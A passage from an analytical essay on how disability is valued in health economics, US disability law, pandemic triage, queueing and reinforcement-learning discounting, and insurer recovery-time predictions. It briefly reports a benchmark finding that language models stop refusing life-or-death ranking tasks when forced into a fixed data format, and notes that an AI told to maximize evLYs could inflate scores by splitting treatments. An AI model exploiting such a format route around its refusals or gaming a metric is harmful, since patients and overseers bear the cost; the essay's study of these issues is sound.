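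The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further in *The Minority Body* (2016), a book about physical disability. She argues that disability is a "mere difference", comparable to being gay or being male, and doesn't by itself make a person worse off overall. On her view, it can be bad in some respects, such as when it causes pain or rules out an activity someone loves, and good in others. It can also be bad overall for a particular person. But she denies that disabled people would still tend to be worse off in a society without prejudice and barriers.

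Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people report about their own lives. Critics discount a disabled person's contentment as an adjustment to misfortune, though nobody discounts a man's contentment as an adjustment to being male. Barnes rejects the critics' argument because it assumes what it is supposed to prove, that disability is a misfortune.

Barnes's critics, including Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, ask why it would be wrong to disable someone if being disabled isn't worse. Barnes answers that it is wrong to force a large change on a person who hasn't agreed to it, and that becoming disabled is hard even if being disabled isn't worse. This is persuasive about adults but less so about newborns, who have no earlier way of life to lose. The household surveys also pose a problem for her view, although they can't separate the effect of an impairment from the effect of losing a job or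 being shut out of buildings.

A reader can doubt the 0.4 without accepting all of Barnes's view. Respondents who imagine the burden of a disability are also imagining stigma, unemployment and inaccessible buildings. If these account for half of the 0.6 lost to the injury, the score without them would be 0.7, and saving the injured person would produce 21 QALYs instead of 12. An agency that keeps using 0.4 gives disabled people a weaker claim to medical care because other people have treated them badly.

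Raising the score strengthens disabled people's claim to have their lives saved, but it weakens their claim to treatment for the disability itself. At a score of 0.4, curing the injury for 30 years produces 18 QALYs. At 0.7, it produces only 9, so an agency with a fixed limit per QALY would pay half as much for the cure. At 1, the cure produces no QALYs.

### Equal years and the vanishing cure

The *equal value of life years* (evLY) measure is meant to raise the value of saving disabled people's lives without that drawback. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their cost, developed it and publishes it alongside QALYs. Analysts score every year of life that a treatment adds at 0.851, the average health of the US population. Saving the person with the spinal injury therefore produces 30 × 0.851 = 25.5 evLYs, the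 same as saving the healthy person. Analysts use ordinary health scores for years that patients would have lived anyway, so a treatment that improves those years still gets credit.

The trouble starts when one treatment both saves a life and cures a disability.

| Treatment | QALYs | evLYs |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the life, injury remains | 12 | 25.5 |
| Saves the life and cures the injury | 30 | 25.5 |
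| Cures the injury in someone who would have lived anyway | 18 | 18 |

The second treatment scores no higher than the first in evLYs. A health agency using only this measure would have no reason to pay more for it, although almost any patient with the injury who wanted to walk again would. Likewise, a drug that extends life but causes constant nausea would score the same as one that extends life equally without nausea.

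Changing the 0.851 to some other number wouldn't help. Suppose saving a life that will continue with the injury is worth S, and then curing the injury is worth C. If benefits can be added together, a treatment that does both is worth S + C. But if saving a life counts the same with or without the injury, that treatment is also worth S, so C must be zero. It is therefore impossible to use a single sum, value saved lives equally, and give some credit for the cure all at once. Economists call this the *QALY trap*.

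In the 1990s, the people who built the original disability-adjusted life year (DALY) asked health experts to make two person trade-offs, one between extending the lives of healthy people and those of disabled people, and another between extending lives and curing disabilities. The experts then had to make their answers consistent. An expert who first treated 100 disabled lives as equal to 100 healthy ones had in effect given the disability a score of 1, the same as full health, and would then have had to say that no number of cures was worth a single life. The health researchers Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected in 1999 that the exercise pushed people into valuing disabled lives less. Their objection seems fair, because experts who thought both that the lives were equal and that a cure was worth something had no way to record both views.

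The evLY also gives different totals for the same outcome. If one treatment saves the injured person and a separate treatment later cures the injury, analysts will credit the first with 25.5 evLYs. When they assess the second, the patient would live the 30 years even without it, so they credit the cure with another 18, for a total of 43.5 evLYs over 30 years of life. A company could increase its product's score by splitting it in two without making any patient better off, and an AI system told to maximize evLYs would have an incentive to do the same.

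The National Council on Disability, an independent agency that advises the President and Congress, has described several other alternatives to the QALY. One of them, *Health Years in Total*, scores added years and improvements in quality separately, then sums them. Saving the injured person counts as 30, the same as saving the healthy one, and curing the injury adds 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the cure counts again. But a treatment that saves and cures an injured person now scores 48 and outranks one that saves someone who was healthy all along, so the two are again valued unequally, this time to the healthy person's disadvantage.

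A better solution is to stop using one number to value both keeping people alive and relieving their disabilities. Two people can have an equal claim to be kept alive even if one will have more pain or fewer opportunities afterward. A health service could respect that claim by paying the same amount for a year of anyone's life, then use quality scores to decide how much more to pay for a treatment that also relieves a disability. Harris's distinction between choosing among patients and choosing a treatment for one patient supports this approach. The health service would still have to decide how many cures to give up to save one life, but it would have to decide openly because the scores would no longer include an answer.

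### What American law allows

Congress and federal regulators have restricted QALYs without banning them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled people, from deciding what it covers or pays for by using a cost-per-QALY threshold or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability. An asthma and allergy patients' group, AAFA (2023), quotes this clause in a letter to regulators and stresses that it applies to more than life extension. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but bars it from using evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

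The broadest restriction came in 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote its regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Section 504 prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds, including state Medicaid programs and most hospitals. *Value assessment methods* (2024), § 84.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids recipients to deny someone a service, or give them a worse chance of getting it, by relying on any "measure, assessment, or tool" that assigns less value to added years of life because of a disability. This wording seems broad enough to cover software.

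In *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), HHS declined to list forbidden methods because it thought a method's legality depends on how people use it. A university researcher may calculate QALYs in a study, but a Medicaid program could break the law by using the same figures to refuse a drug.

HHS also decided that credit for better quality of life can't make up for a discount on added years. Suppose people with a disability scored at 0.4 would live another 20 years, and a drug raises their score to 0.7 and adds ten years. The improvement in the first 20 years is worth 6 QALYs. The ten added years are worth 7 QALYs, 3 fewer than they would be in full health. The gain of 6 is larger than the discount of 3, but HHS would still prohibit a recipient of its funding from using the calculation to limit access to the drug.

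Many commenters wanted § 84.57 to cover quality of life as well. HHS refused, reasoning that disabled people often benefit when a drug can be priced higher for improving their lives. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), an advocacy group that opposes QALYs, called this view of discrimination too narrow in *HHS Finalizes the Regulations on Section 504 of the Rehab Act*. PIPC welcomed HHS's statement that a different provision, § 84.56, would probably prohibit discounting someone's quality of life to deny them treatment.

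HHS's position makes sense because a ban on all quality scores would remove the usual way of showing that a treatment for a disability is worth paying for. But the position can still disadvantage disabled people whose other impairments limit how much a treatment can improve their scores.

The consumer group Families USA (2024) urged HHS to state explicitly that measures such as the evLY would remain available for setting drug prices. HHS didn't endorse any measure by name, but it wrote that a measure that doesn't discount life extension probably complies with § 84.57. DREDF argued in 2021 that using QALYs is illegal even if an agency also considers evLYs. HHS partly agreed, warning that a combined measure could be unlawful if a discount on added years contributes to the price or the decision.

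Several states then sued to overturn the entire 2024 rule, in a case now called *Texas v. Kennedy*. They objected mainly to its *integration mandate*, which required states to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, such as their own homes rather than an institution. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal disability law didn't authorize such a mandate, and the government stopped defending it. On August 31, Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS filed a *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) asking the court to strike the integration provisions. The judge agreed on September 23.

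The parties did not ask the judge to strike Section 84.57. According to *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, he removed only the integration provisions they had asked him to strike. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by disability and civil rights groups, confirms that the rest of the rule stands. A state Medicaid program therefore still may not discount a year of a disabled person's life when it decides whether to cover a drug, but HHS no longer has its own regulation requiring the state to help that person live at home. The underlying statutes and *Olmstead v. L.C.*, the Supreme Court's 1999 decision against unjustified institutionalization, remain in force.

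The protection against discounting is less secure than it was in 2024. The court dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states can bring them again. HHS, which enforces § 84.57, has also just agreed to give up another part of the same rule.

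## Ranking patients when care runs short

A hospital that runs out of ventilators has to choose between patients already in its beds, whereas an agency that uses QALYs decides what to pay for a drug before any particular patient takes it. In early 2020, when doctors expected COVID-19 to cause such shortages, American states and hospitals turned to their *crisis standards of care*, plans for allocating treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. Jirik (2020), in *Disability and Rationing of Care amid COVID-19*, described the usual goal of these plans as saving the most people with the fewest resources. She called considering a patient's other illnesses and future needs in these decisions "updated eugenic thought".

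A policy of saving the most lives counts every life equally, so it should avoid the objection to QALYs, but this depends on how hospitals predict who will survive and how they handle patients who need longer treatment.

### How hospitals scored patients

Most plans started from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which doctors devised in the 1990s to describe how sick an intensive care patient is. They rate the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys each from 0 for normal to 4 for failing. Totals run from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a greater risk of death. *Winning the Lottery*, a 2025 simulation study, compared six American protocols that all used SOFA but set different cutoffs. New York treated a score above 11 as a poor prognosis, while a Maryland protocol set the cutoff at 14.

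Doctors score brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert person usually scores 15, which adds nothing to the SOFA total. Someone who never speaks, perhaps because of cerebral palsy, may get only 1 for speech while wide awake. Their total is then 4 + 1 + 6 = 11, which adds 2 points to SOFA. Someone who can neither speak nor move their limbs could get a total of 6, which adds 3. A person on long-term dialysis can have the maximum 4 SOFA points for kidneys before catching the virus.

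Suppose two patients each have 10 SOFA points from COVID-19, and one of them doesn't speak. Not speaking adds 2 points, and the total of 12 puts that patient over New York's cutoff, although not speaking has no bearing on whether their lungs will recover. The legal website JD Supra reported that disability groups worried SOFA misjudged people who were otherwise healthy and likely to survive. Doctors can fix this particular fault by leaving out points that a patient would have had before falling ill.

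Some plans also considered how long a patient would live after leaving the hospital. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* (2025) describes a rule that multiplies the chance of survival by remaining life expectancy. A patient with a 60% chance and 15 years to live scores 9, and one with a 40% chance and 30 years scores 12, so the ventilator goes to the person less likely to survive. The rule gives lower priority to people with life-shortening disabilities, even though it doesn't discount a year of disabled life. Williams objects to using life expectancy in organ transplant decisions because racism and ableism in medicine help determine how long people live.

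In Britain the dispute was about the use of the Clinical Frailty Scale, which Canadian researchers developed for older people. It runs from 1 for very fit to 9 for terminally ill. Anyone who depends completely on others for personal care scores 7, whatever the cause and even if their health is stable. On March 20, 2020, NICE told hospitals to score adults on admission and consider the result when deciding about intensive care. A score of 5 or more raised doubts about whether the patient would benefit. On its face, the guidance applied to a 25-year-old with cerebral palsy, who would score 7 if they needed someone to wash and dress them.

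Charities objected, including Mencap, which represents people with learning disabilities. On March 25 NICE amended the guideline to tell doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually instead. The amendment makes medical sense because an 80-year-old who loses the ability to dress is often in general decline, while a young adult who has always needed help may be in excellent health. It corrected a bad proxy for survival but did not change the guideline's goal.

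### What the American complaints changed

According to Disability Scoop's *States Pressured To Remove Disability Bias From Medical Care Guidelines* (2020), advocacy groups filed complaints against nearly a dozen states with the Office for Civil Rights at HHS, which had issued guidance on March 28. Persad (2020), in *How Triage During COVID-19 Can be Fair to Patients with Disabilities*, pointed out that this guidance still let doctors consider a disability in an individual assessment based on evidence.

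Some states had excluded people outright. Alabama's 2010 criteria ordered hospitals to "not offer mechanical ventilator support for patients" with certain intellectual and cognitive disabilities, according to the Center for Public Representation, one of the groups that complained. Bagenstos, a law professor who also represented some of the complainants, reports in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020) that Tennessee ruled out critical care in a shortage for people with spinal muscular atrophy who needed help with daily activities. These exclusions are hard to defend even as a way of saving the most lives. An intellectual disability doesn't by itself make someone likely to die of pneumonia, so a hospital following Alabama's criteria could have given a ventilator to a patient less likely to survive than the one it turned away.

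Alabama settled first. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state had published new guidelines in February, but some of its web pages still showed the 2010 criteria. Alabama agreed to remove the criteria, say publicly that they were not in effect, and keep similar exclusions and strict age cutoffs out of future plans.

Utah revised its crisis standards much more extensively in August. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists changes to almost every part of the ranking.

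| What the plan counted | How disability could lower a patient's priority | Utah's change |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or need for daily help | Exclusion whatever the odds of survival | Assess each patient individually |
| Short-term survival score | Extra points for lasting traits unrelated to survival | Adjust the score when accuracy requires it |
| Long-term life expectancy | Fewer expected years | Stop counting it |
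| Amount and duration of treatment | Slower recovery | Stop counting it |

Utah also told hospitals not to reallocate a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. Otherwise someone who had used one for years could lose it by seeking treatment. The state barred hospitals from pressuring patients to give up life-sustaining care.

HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) describes a narrower change than Utah's. Utah stopped considering how long any patient would need treatment, while Tennessee barred hospitals from considering this on the basis of age or disability. HHS's crisis guidance for its Indian Health Service forbids giving a patient lower priority because a disability will require more treatment, and defines short-term survival as living until discharge.

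The Alabama and Utah cases both ended without a finding of liability, so neither settled what the law requires. There is also little evidence of how the plans affected patients. Bagenstos noted in May 2020 that American hospitals seemed to have got through the first wave without overt rationing.

### Fifteen ventilator-days

Adjusting SOFA and dropping exclusions can help a hospital save more lives, but ignoring how long patients will need a ventilator can lead it to save fewer. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator free for 15 days. Three patients need it for 5 days each, and a fourth, whose muscle disease slows recovery, needs it for all 15. Each will live if they get their full time on it and die if they don't. For simplicity, assume that anyone can wait their turn.

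A hospital can save either three patients or a fourth who needs three times as much of a scarce resource as each of the others. If it saves the three, the fourth is left untreated only because of how much they need, not because anyone scored their life lower or underestimated their chance of survival.

To save the most people, the hospital should rank patients by their chance of survival divided by the days they need. The three quicker patients each score 1/5, and the slower one scores 1/15. A patient with better odds can still rank lower because they need more days. If each of the three has a 40% chance of survival and the slower patient has a 90% chance, the hospital can expect 1.2 survivors from treating the three and 0.9 from treating the one.

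With survival certain again, the alternatives are as follows.

| Rule | Slower patient's chance | Each quicker patient's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| Draw names in random order | 25% | 75% | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin between the one and the three | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Put the slower patient first | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A plan that ignores duration leaves all four patients tied on survival. Five of the six protocols in *Winning the Lottery* had a lottery or other tie-break. If the hospital draws lots and the slower patient's name comes first, that patient gets all 15 days. If another name comes first, only ten days remain, which is too few for the slower patient, so the other two get them. Ignoring duration and drawing lots therefore saves an average of 2.5 patients instead of three.

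The case for saving the three is that each has as much to lose as the fourth. Harsanyi's chooser, who might turn out to be any of the four, would also prefer saving the three, because it offers a 75% chance of survival, compared with 62.5% under the random draw. Persad (2020) argues in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* that disability law allows hospitals to consider how much of a scarce treatment a patient will probably use, even if some disabled patients lose out. He compares this to physical distancing and postponed operations, which also burdened some disabled people but saved more patients.

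However, someone with a muscle disease, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, already knows which patient they would be. They would have no chance in this shortage or the next one like it. That seems the best argument for a lottery, which gives them some chance each time. It also makes sense of Tennessee's wording, which apparently still lets a hospital count the extra days of a patient with a severe infection, but not those of someone whose disability would make them need extra days in every emergency.

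A lottery is harder to defend as the differences in patients' survival odds grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers favor a lottery except as a last resort, and that some would give patients unequal chances instead. Some advocates went well beyond Utah's changes. Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 crisis triage* (2020) reports that Congress was asked to ban comparing survival odds among patients likely to benefit from treatment. If one such patient had a 90% chance of survival with treatment and another had 55%, a hospital that could treat only one would save 0.725 lives on average by tossing a coin, instead of 0.9 by treating the first.

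A simpler argument for excluding duration is that hospitals may predict it badly. If doctors assume from a diagnosis that a patient will need a ventilator for 15 days, but the patient would need it for only 5, giving that patient lower priority saves nobody. Hospitals are also partly predicting who the other patients will be. People who need a ventilator can't wait ten days for one, so some of those whom the hospital hopes to save with the later days may not have fallen ill yet when the patient who needs longer care arrives.

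Even with perfect predictions, ignoring treatment length reduces the number of survivors less when few patients need long treatment. Suppose the hospital has 55 ventilator-days for 20 patients, of whom 19 need 5 days each and one needs 15. It can save 11 people by treating only patients who need 5 days. If it draws names at random and skips anyone whose treatment no longer fits, the patient who needs 15 days has a 45% chance of being treated, and the expected number of survivors is 10.1. That is about 8% fewer, compared with 17% in the four-patient case.

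Persad also argues that saving more people will save more disabled people, according to a summary of the debate in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. In the example, drawing names at random instead of counting duration raises the slower patient's chance from zero to 45% but lowers each quicker patient's from about 58% to 51%. Counting duration therefore saves more disabled people only if at least 7 of the 19 quicker patients are disabled too. That might be true in a ward full of people with chronic illnesses, but it isn't guaranteed, and in either case counting duration leaves the person with the muscle disease no chance.

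Bagenstos reads the law differently from Persad. He relies on *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), in which the Supreme Court said that a state can't define a benefit in a way that denies qualified disabled people meaningful access to it. In his view, doctors may count an existing disability against a patient only if it would stop the treatment from working or kill the patient very soon anyway. He writes that even a lottery would be fairer than making disabled people bear the burden.

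The NYU Journal of Legislation and Public Policy's *Open Letter to Yale Law Journal Denouncing Ableism and Eugenics*, whose signatories included 150 students and others from more than 25 law schools, accused Persad of turning disability law against the people it protects. But Persad and Bagenstos both reject quality-of-life judgments in triage, as Jotwell notes. They disagree about whether a hospital may let a disabled patient die to save several others, which would be a hard question even if nobody were prejudiced.

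### The death of Michael Hickson

Hickson, a 46-year-old Black man, had been quadriplegic and brain-injured since a cardiac arrest in 2017. He was admitted to St. David's South Austin Medical Center in Texas with COVID-19 in June 2020 and died on June 11. Williams writes that the medical team denied him a ventilator, food and water because they thought treatment would not give him a sufficient quality of life, and compares their decision to the Nazi killing of disabled people. His wife, Melissa, wanted treatment to continue. She recorded a doctor telling her that he didn't have much quality of life, and agreeing when she asked if that was because of his paralysis and brain injury.

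The hospital said that it had enough capacity and that his disability was not the reason for stopping invasive treatment. It said he was dying of pneumonia, sepsis and organ failure. A court had given a guardian authority over his care in place of his wife, and the hospital said the guardian had agreed with the doctors to stop the treatment.

If the hospital had room, the decision not to give Hickson more treatment was not triage, and nobody can defend it as a way of saving someone else. It would have to rest on whether more treatment could have helped him. The recording is good evidence that at least one doctor considered Hickson's disability in that judgment, but it can't show whether he would have lived with more treatment.

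### How doctors and language models choose

Doctors left to their own judgment may do no better than the protocols. For *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (2026), Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues asked 125 Israeli physicians and medical students to rank eight imaginary men for ventilators. All were 50 and had the same pneumonia and respiratory failure, but half had been paralyzed from the waist down since age 22. The men also differed in whether they had children or a job, partly to disguise the study's purpose.

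The eight men formed four pairs, and the men in each pair differed only in whether they were paralyzed. Although participants could rank patients equally, 61.6% ranked the paralyzed man lower in at least one pair, and 38.4% did so in all four. Participants with more negative attitudes toward disabled people were more likely to rank the paralyzed man lower. The researchers recruited through professional groups and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for Israeli doctors in general.

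No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same test on a language model by asking it to choose between patients who differed only in disability. The closest medical experiments varied other things. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the urgency of children's emergency cases, then added one detail to each case and asked again. The details included a psychiatric history and a limited ability to describe symptoms. The researchers told the models to ignore such information, but one small general-purpose model changed its rating 16% of the time, and 5% of the time after training on triage cases. These rates combine every kind of detail, including race and insurance, so they don't measure disability bias separately.

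In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a version of GPT-5 make 30,618 choices between patients with equal need, prognosis and expected benefit. The eight traits they varied did not include disability. The model tended to favor groups that often face discrimination. Being Indigenous instead of white raised a patient's chance of selection by about 31 percentage points, while having a high-status job instead of hourly service work lowered it by about 20. The model also favored whichever patient came first, picking that patient 77% of the time.

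Outside medicine, models have tended to favor disabled people. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) gave nine models dilemmas such as whom to rescue from the sea or throw out of a sinking balloon. Across 50,400 trials covering seven traits, the models generally preferred people labeled "Disabled" to people labeled "Non-disabled". In *KillBench* (2026), the company White Circle tested 15 models in 20 life-or-death scenarios. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro protected amputees more than any other group.

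White Circle also found that models refused far less often when they had to answer in a fixed data format. GPT-5.4 refused 86% of the military scenarios in ordinary text and none in the fixed format. Hospital software would probably use a fixed format too, so a model's refusal to rank people in conversation is little protection.

None of these experiments tested the hardest case, in which treating one patient who recovers slowly means not treating three who recover quickly. A model can favor patients described as "disabled" and still choose the three, because it can make that choice without considering disability. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of days of care each patient needs separately from the diagnosis, and keep the odds of survival equal.

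## Rewarding speed: queues, deadlines and expected recovery times

A hospital that ranks patients by their chance of survival per day on a ventilator applies a special case of a rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Under the *cμ rule* ("c-mu"), a server takes the person with the highest c × μ first, where c is the penalty assigned to each minute that person waits and μ is the *service rate*, the number of tasks like theirs the server can finish per minute. With a single server, the rule gives the lowest expected total penalty for waiting, according to *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018).

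### Short tasks first

Suppose Rosa and Carl arrive together at a benefits office with one caseworker. Carl's application takes 20 minutes. Rosa's takes 60, because she answers through a speech device. If Carl goes first, he finishes after 20 minutes and Rosa after 80, so their completion times add up to 100 minutes. If Rosa goes first, she finishes after 60 minutes and Carl after 80, which adds up to 140 minutes.

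Serving Rosa first makes Carl wait 60 minutes, while serving Carl first makes Rosa wait 20. Rosa should go first only if a minute of her waiting counts more than three times as much as a minute of his. The rule gives the same answer, since if their minutes count equally, Carl scores 1/20, three times Rosa's 1/60. The comparison also works in a longer line, because swapping two people who are next to each other doesn't change when anyone else finishes.

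Nothing in this calculation refers to disability, and the result is hard to object to on a single morning. Someone who only wanted to keep the longest wait as short as possible would also serve Carl first, because the longest wait would then be 20 minutes instead of 60.

Rosa has better grounds for disputing the inputs. The office probably assumes that a minute of waiting is equally bad for everyone because it has never asked. If sitting for long causes her pain, or her paid assistant leaves at noon, a minute of waiting may well be more than three times as bad for her as for Carl. The office may also be partly responsible for the 60 minutes. If a form that worked with her device took 25 minutes, she would finish after 45 even with Carl going first, and neither would lose anything.

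*On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* shows that a scheduler can estimate service rates from the tasks it has finished and apply the cμ rule to those estimates, so nobody has to specify in advance who is slow. In many settings, the extra waiting cost from starting without known service rates stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.

Waiting costs are harder to learn. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) considers jobs that an AI model has sorted into classes, sometimes wrongly. Its version of the rule gives each predicted class a waiting cost that blends the costs of the jobs the model put there. Suppose nine of ten people labeled "routine" have a waiting cost of 1, and the tenth, who will lose her home aide if her application is late, has a cost of 11. A simple average gives everyone with that label a cost of 2, so the scheduler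 gives her far less priority than her own cost would justify. This may be the best the scheduler can do with the information it has, but adding a question about urgent deadlines to the form would help her more than a better formula would.

The rule also applies to AI systems' queues. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of a processor handling language model requests, serving classes of requests in cμ order minimizes the total cost of waiting. A request that takes more processing, perhaps a blind user's request for a detailed description of a photograph, then goes behind quicker ones unless the provider assigns it a higher waiting cost.

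### When short tasks keep arriving

If someone like Carl arrives every 20 minutes, the caseworker always has a short application to handle, so under this rule Rosa never gets her turn. Computer scientists call this *starvation*.

Leaving Rosa waiting forever isn't a malfunction, because it causes less total waiting than helping her. If the caseworker stopped to help her, three short applications would pile up. With no spare time to clear them, three people would be waiting at every moment from then on, instead of only Rosa.

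Some spare capacity helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a short application arrives every 25 minutes and leaves the caseworker 5 free minutes before the next one. Under the standard rule, which is preemptive, the caseworker puts Rosa's application aside whenever a shorter one comes in. Rosa's application needs an hour of work, which fills 12 of those gaps, so it takes five hours to finish.

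One fix is *ageing*, which raises people's priority the longer they wait. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes a version from a 1995 paper by Van Mieghem, in which the cost per minute, c, can rise over time. Suppose everyone's cost starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each hour of waiting. After two hours Rosa's cost is 3, so she scores 3/60, the same as a new arrival's 1/20, and she soon gets her turn. If the office has no spare time, everyone who comes after her then waits an hour, because ageing shares out the shortage but doesn't end it. The designer also has to let the cost rise far enough, because if it levels off at 2, Rosa never reaches the front.

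The other repair is to guarantee long applications a share of the office's time. If the office reserves one hour in every four for them, and nobody is ahead of Rosa in that line, she finishes within four hours however many short applications arrive. Guaranteed shares can also be wasteful. If Rosa and Carl were the only applicants and the caseworker divided each minute equally between them, Carl would finish after 40 minutes instead of 20, and Rosa would still finish after 80. Sharing makes sense when short applications would otherwise keep delaying hers.

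### Discounting a slow recovery

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a *discount factor* once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per week, a benefit that arrives after 10 weeks is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, of its full value. After 50 weeks it's worth 0.61.

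Suppose such a system has one place in a rehabilitation program and two people who need it. Both would learn to walk again, Mina after 10 weeks and Omar after 50. The system gives the place to Mina unless Omar's benefit is at least 1.5 times as large. If both live another 30 years, Mina would walk for 1,550 weeks and Omar for 1,510, a difference of less than 3%. The discount makes his total 33% lower than hers.

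The size of the penalty depends on how often the system acts, a technical choice that few people outside the project would see. If a designer kept the factor at 0.99 but had the system act daily instead of weekly, Mina's benefit would fall to 0.49 and Omar's to 0.03.

A discount is justified when it reflects a real risk that the benefit will never arrive. If there is a 1% chance each week that the program will close, the chance that it lasts 50 weeks is 0.61, and a system that ignored this risk would overestimate Omar's expected benefit. The discount factor is then an estimate of fact, and someone should check it. If the weekly risk is really 0.1%, the two benefits should count for 0.99 and 0.95. If the designer's simulation already includes programs that close and patients who die, discounting for those risks counts them twice.

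Designers often discount future rewards for convenience. An endless stream of rewards adds up to infinity, so plans can't be compared, whereas a reward of 1 a week, multiplied by 0.99 for each week of delay, adds up to 100. Discounting also tends to make training more stable, because distant rewards are hard to estimate. These are good engineering reasons, but they are unrelated to how much walking matters to Omar. A designer can keep the discount for training and then choose between the resulting plans by their undiscounted benefits over a fixed period, such as 30 years.

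Some people think earlier benefits matter more. The economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928, though many economists still discount them. Even if Ramsey was wrong, a discount factor of 0.99 a week is extreme. It cuts the value of a benefit by about 41% for each year of delay. NICE discounts future health at 3.5% a year, which would make Omar's benefit worth only about 3% less than Mina's.

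### Predicting when a patient should go home

Some American health insurers already use predicted recovery times. More than half of the people eligible for Medicare belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and covers their care. A patient who recovers slowly in a nursing facility therefore costs the insurer more. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, manages such stays through naviHealth, which it acquired in 2020. Staff at naviHealth use a tool called nH Predict.

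In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million, then estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should be discharged. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. They also allege that it set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated.

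The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says that only physicians deny coverage, after looking at each case and without relying on the tool. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve more days but can't refuse them. The company says the tool helps them plan for the patient's return home, for example by ordering safety equipment in time.

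However, UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician, who may end coverage. A prediction could therefore affect patients who recover slowly even if everything the company says is true. Suppose 5% of reviews wrongly end someone's coverage. A patient reviewed once has a 5% chance of losing care they need, while one who stays for five reviews has a 23% chance. Medicare requires periodic assessments, so the remedy would be better reviews, or fewer for patients whom everyone expects to recover slowly.

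The alleged 1% target could be harmless if it applied to the average stay, but very harmful if it applied to each one. Suppose five similar patients need 12, 14, 16, 18 and 40 days, and the tool predicts the average, 20, for all of them. If everyone stays as long as they need to, the average stay matches the prediction. But if coordinators make day 20 the deadline for each patient, the one who needs 40 days loses half of their care.

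The predicted recovery time may also be wrong. Past records show how long people stayed, which isn't always how long they needed to stay. If insurers stopped paying too early for some of them, a tool trained on those records would underestimate recovery times. Cutting off new patients' coverage on the predicted date would then produce more records that seemed to confirm the predictions.

Medicare covers a limited number of days in a nursing facility. Its test for coverage requires, among other things, that the patient need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, be able to get it only as an inpatient. The test doesn't include an expected recovery time, and under a 2013 settlement, *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, patients don't have to be improving to qualify. An insurer that ended coverage because a patient had passed the usual recovery date would be applying a different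 test.

### What the evidence shows, and where the lawsuit stands

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, this means that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong overall. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source is a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

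Potter gives more relevant figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorize care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals. Of every 100 refusals, about 10 were overturned on appeal, 2 were upheld, and 88 were never appealed, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

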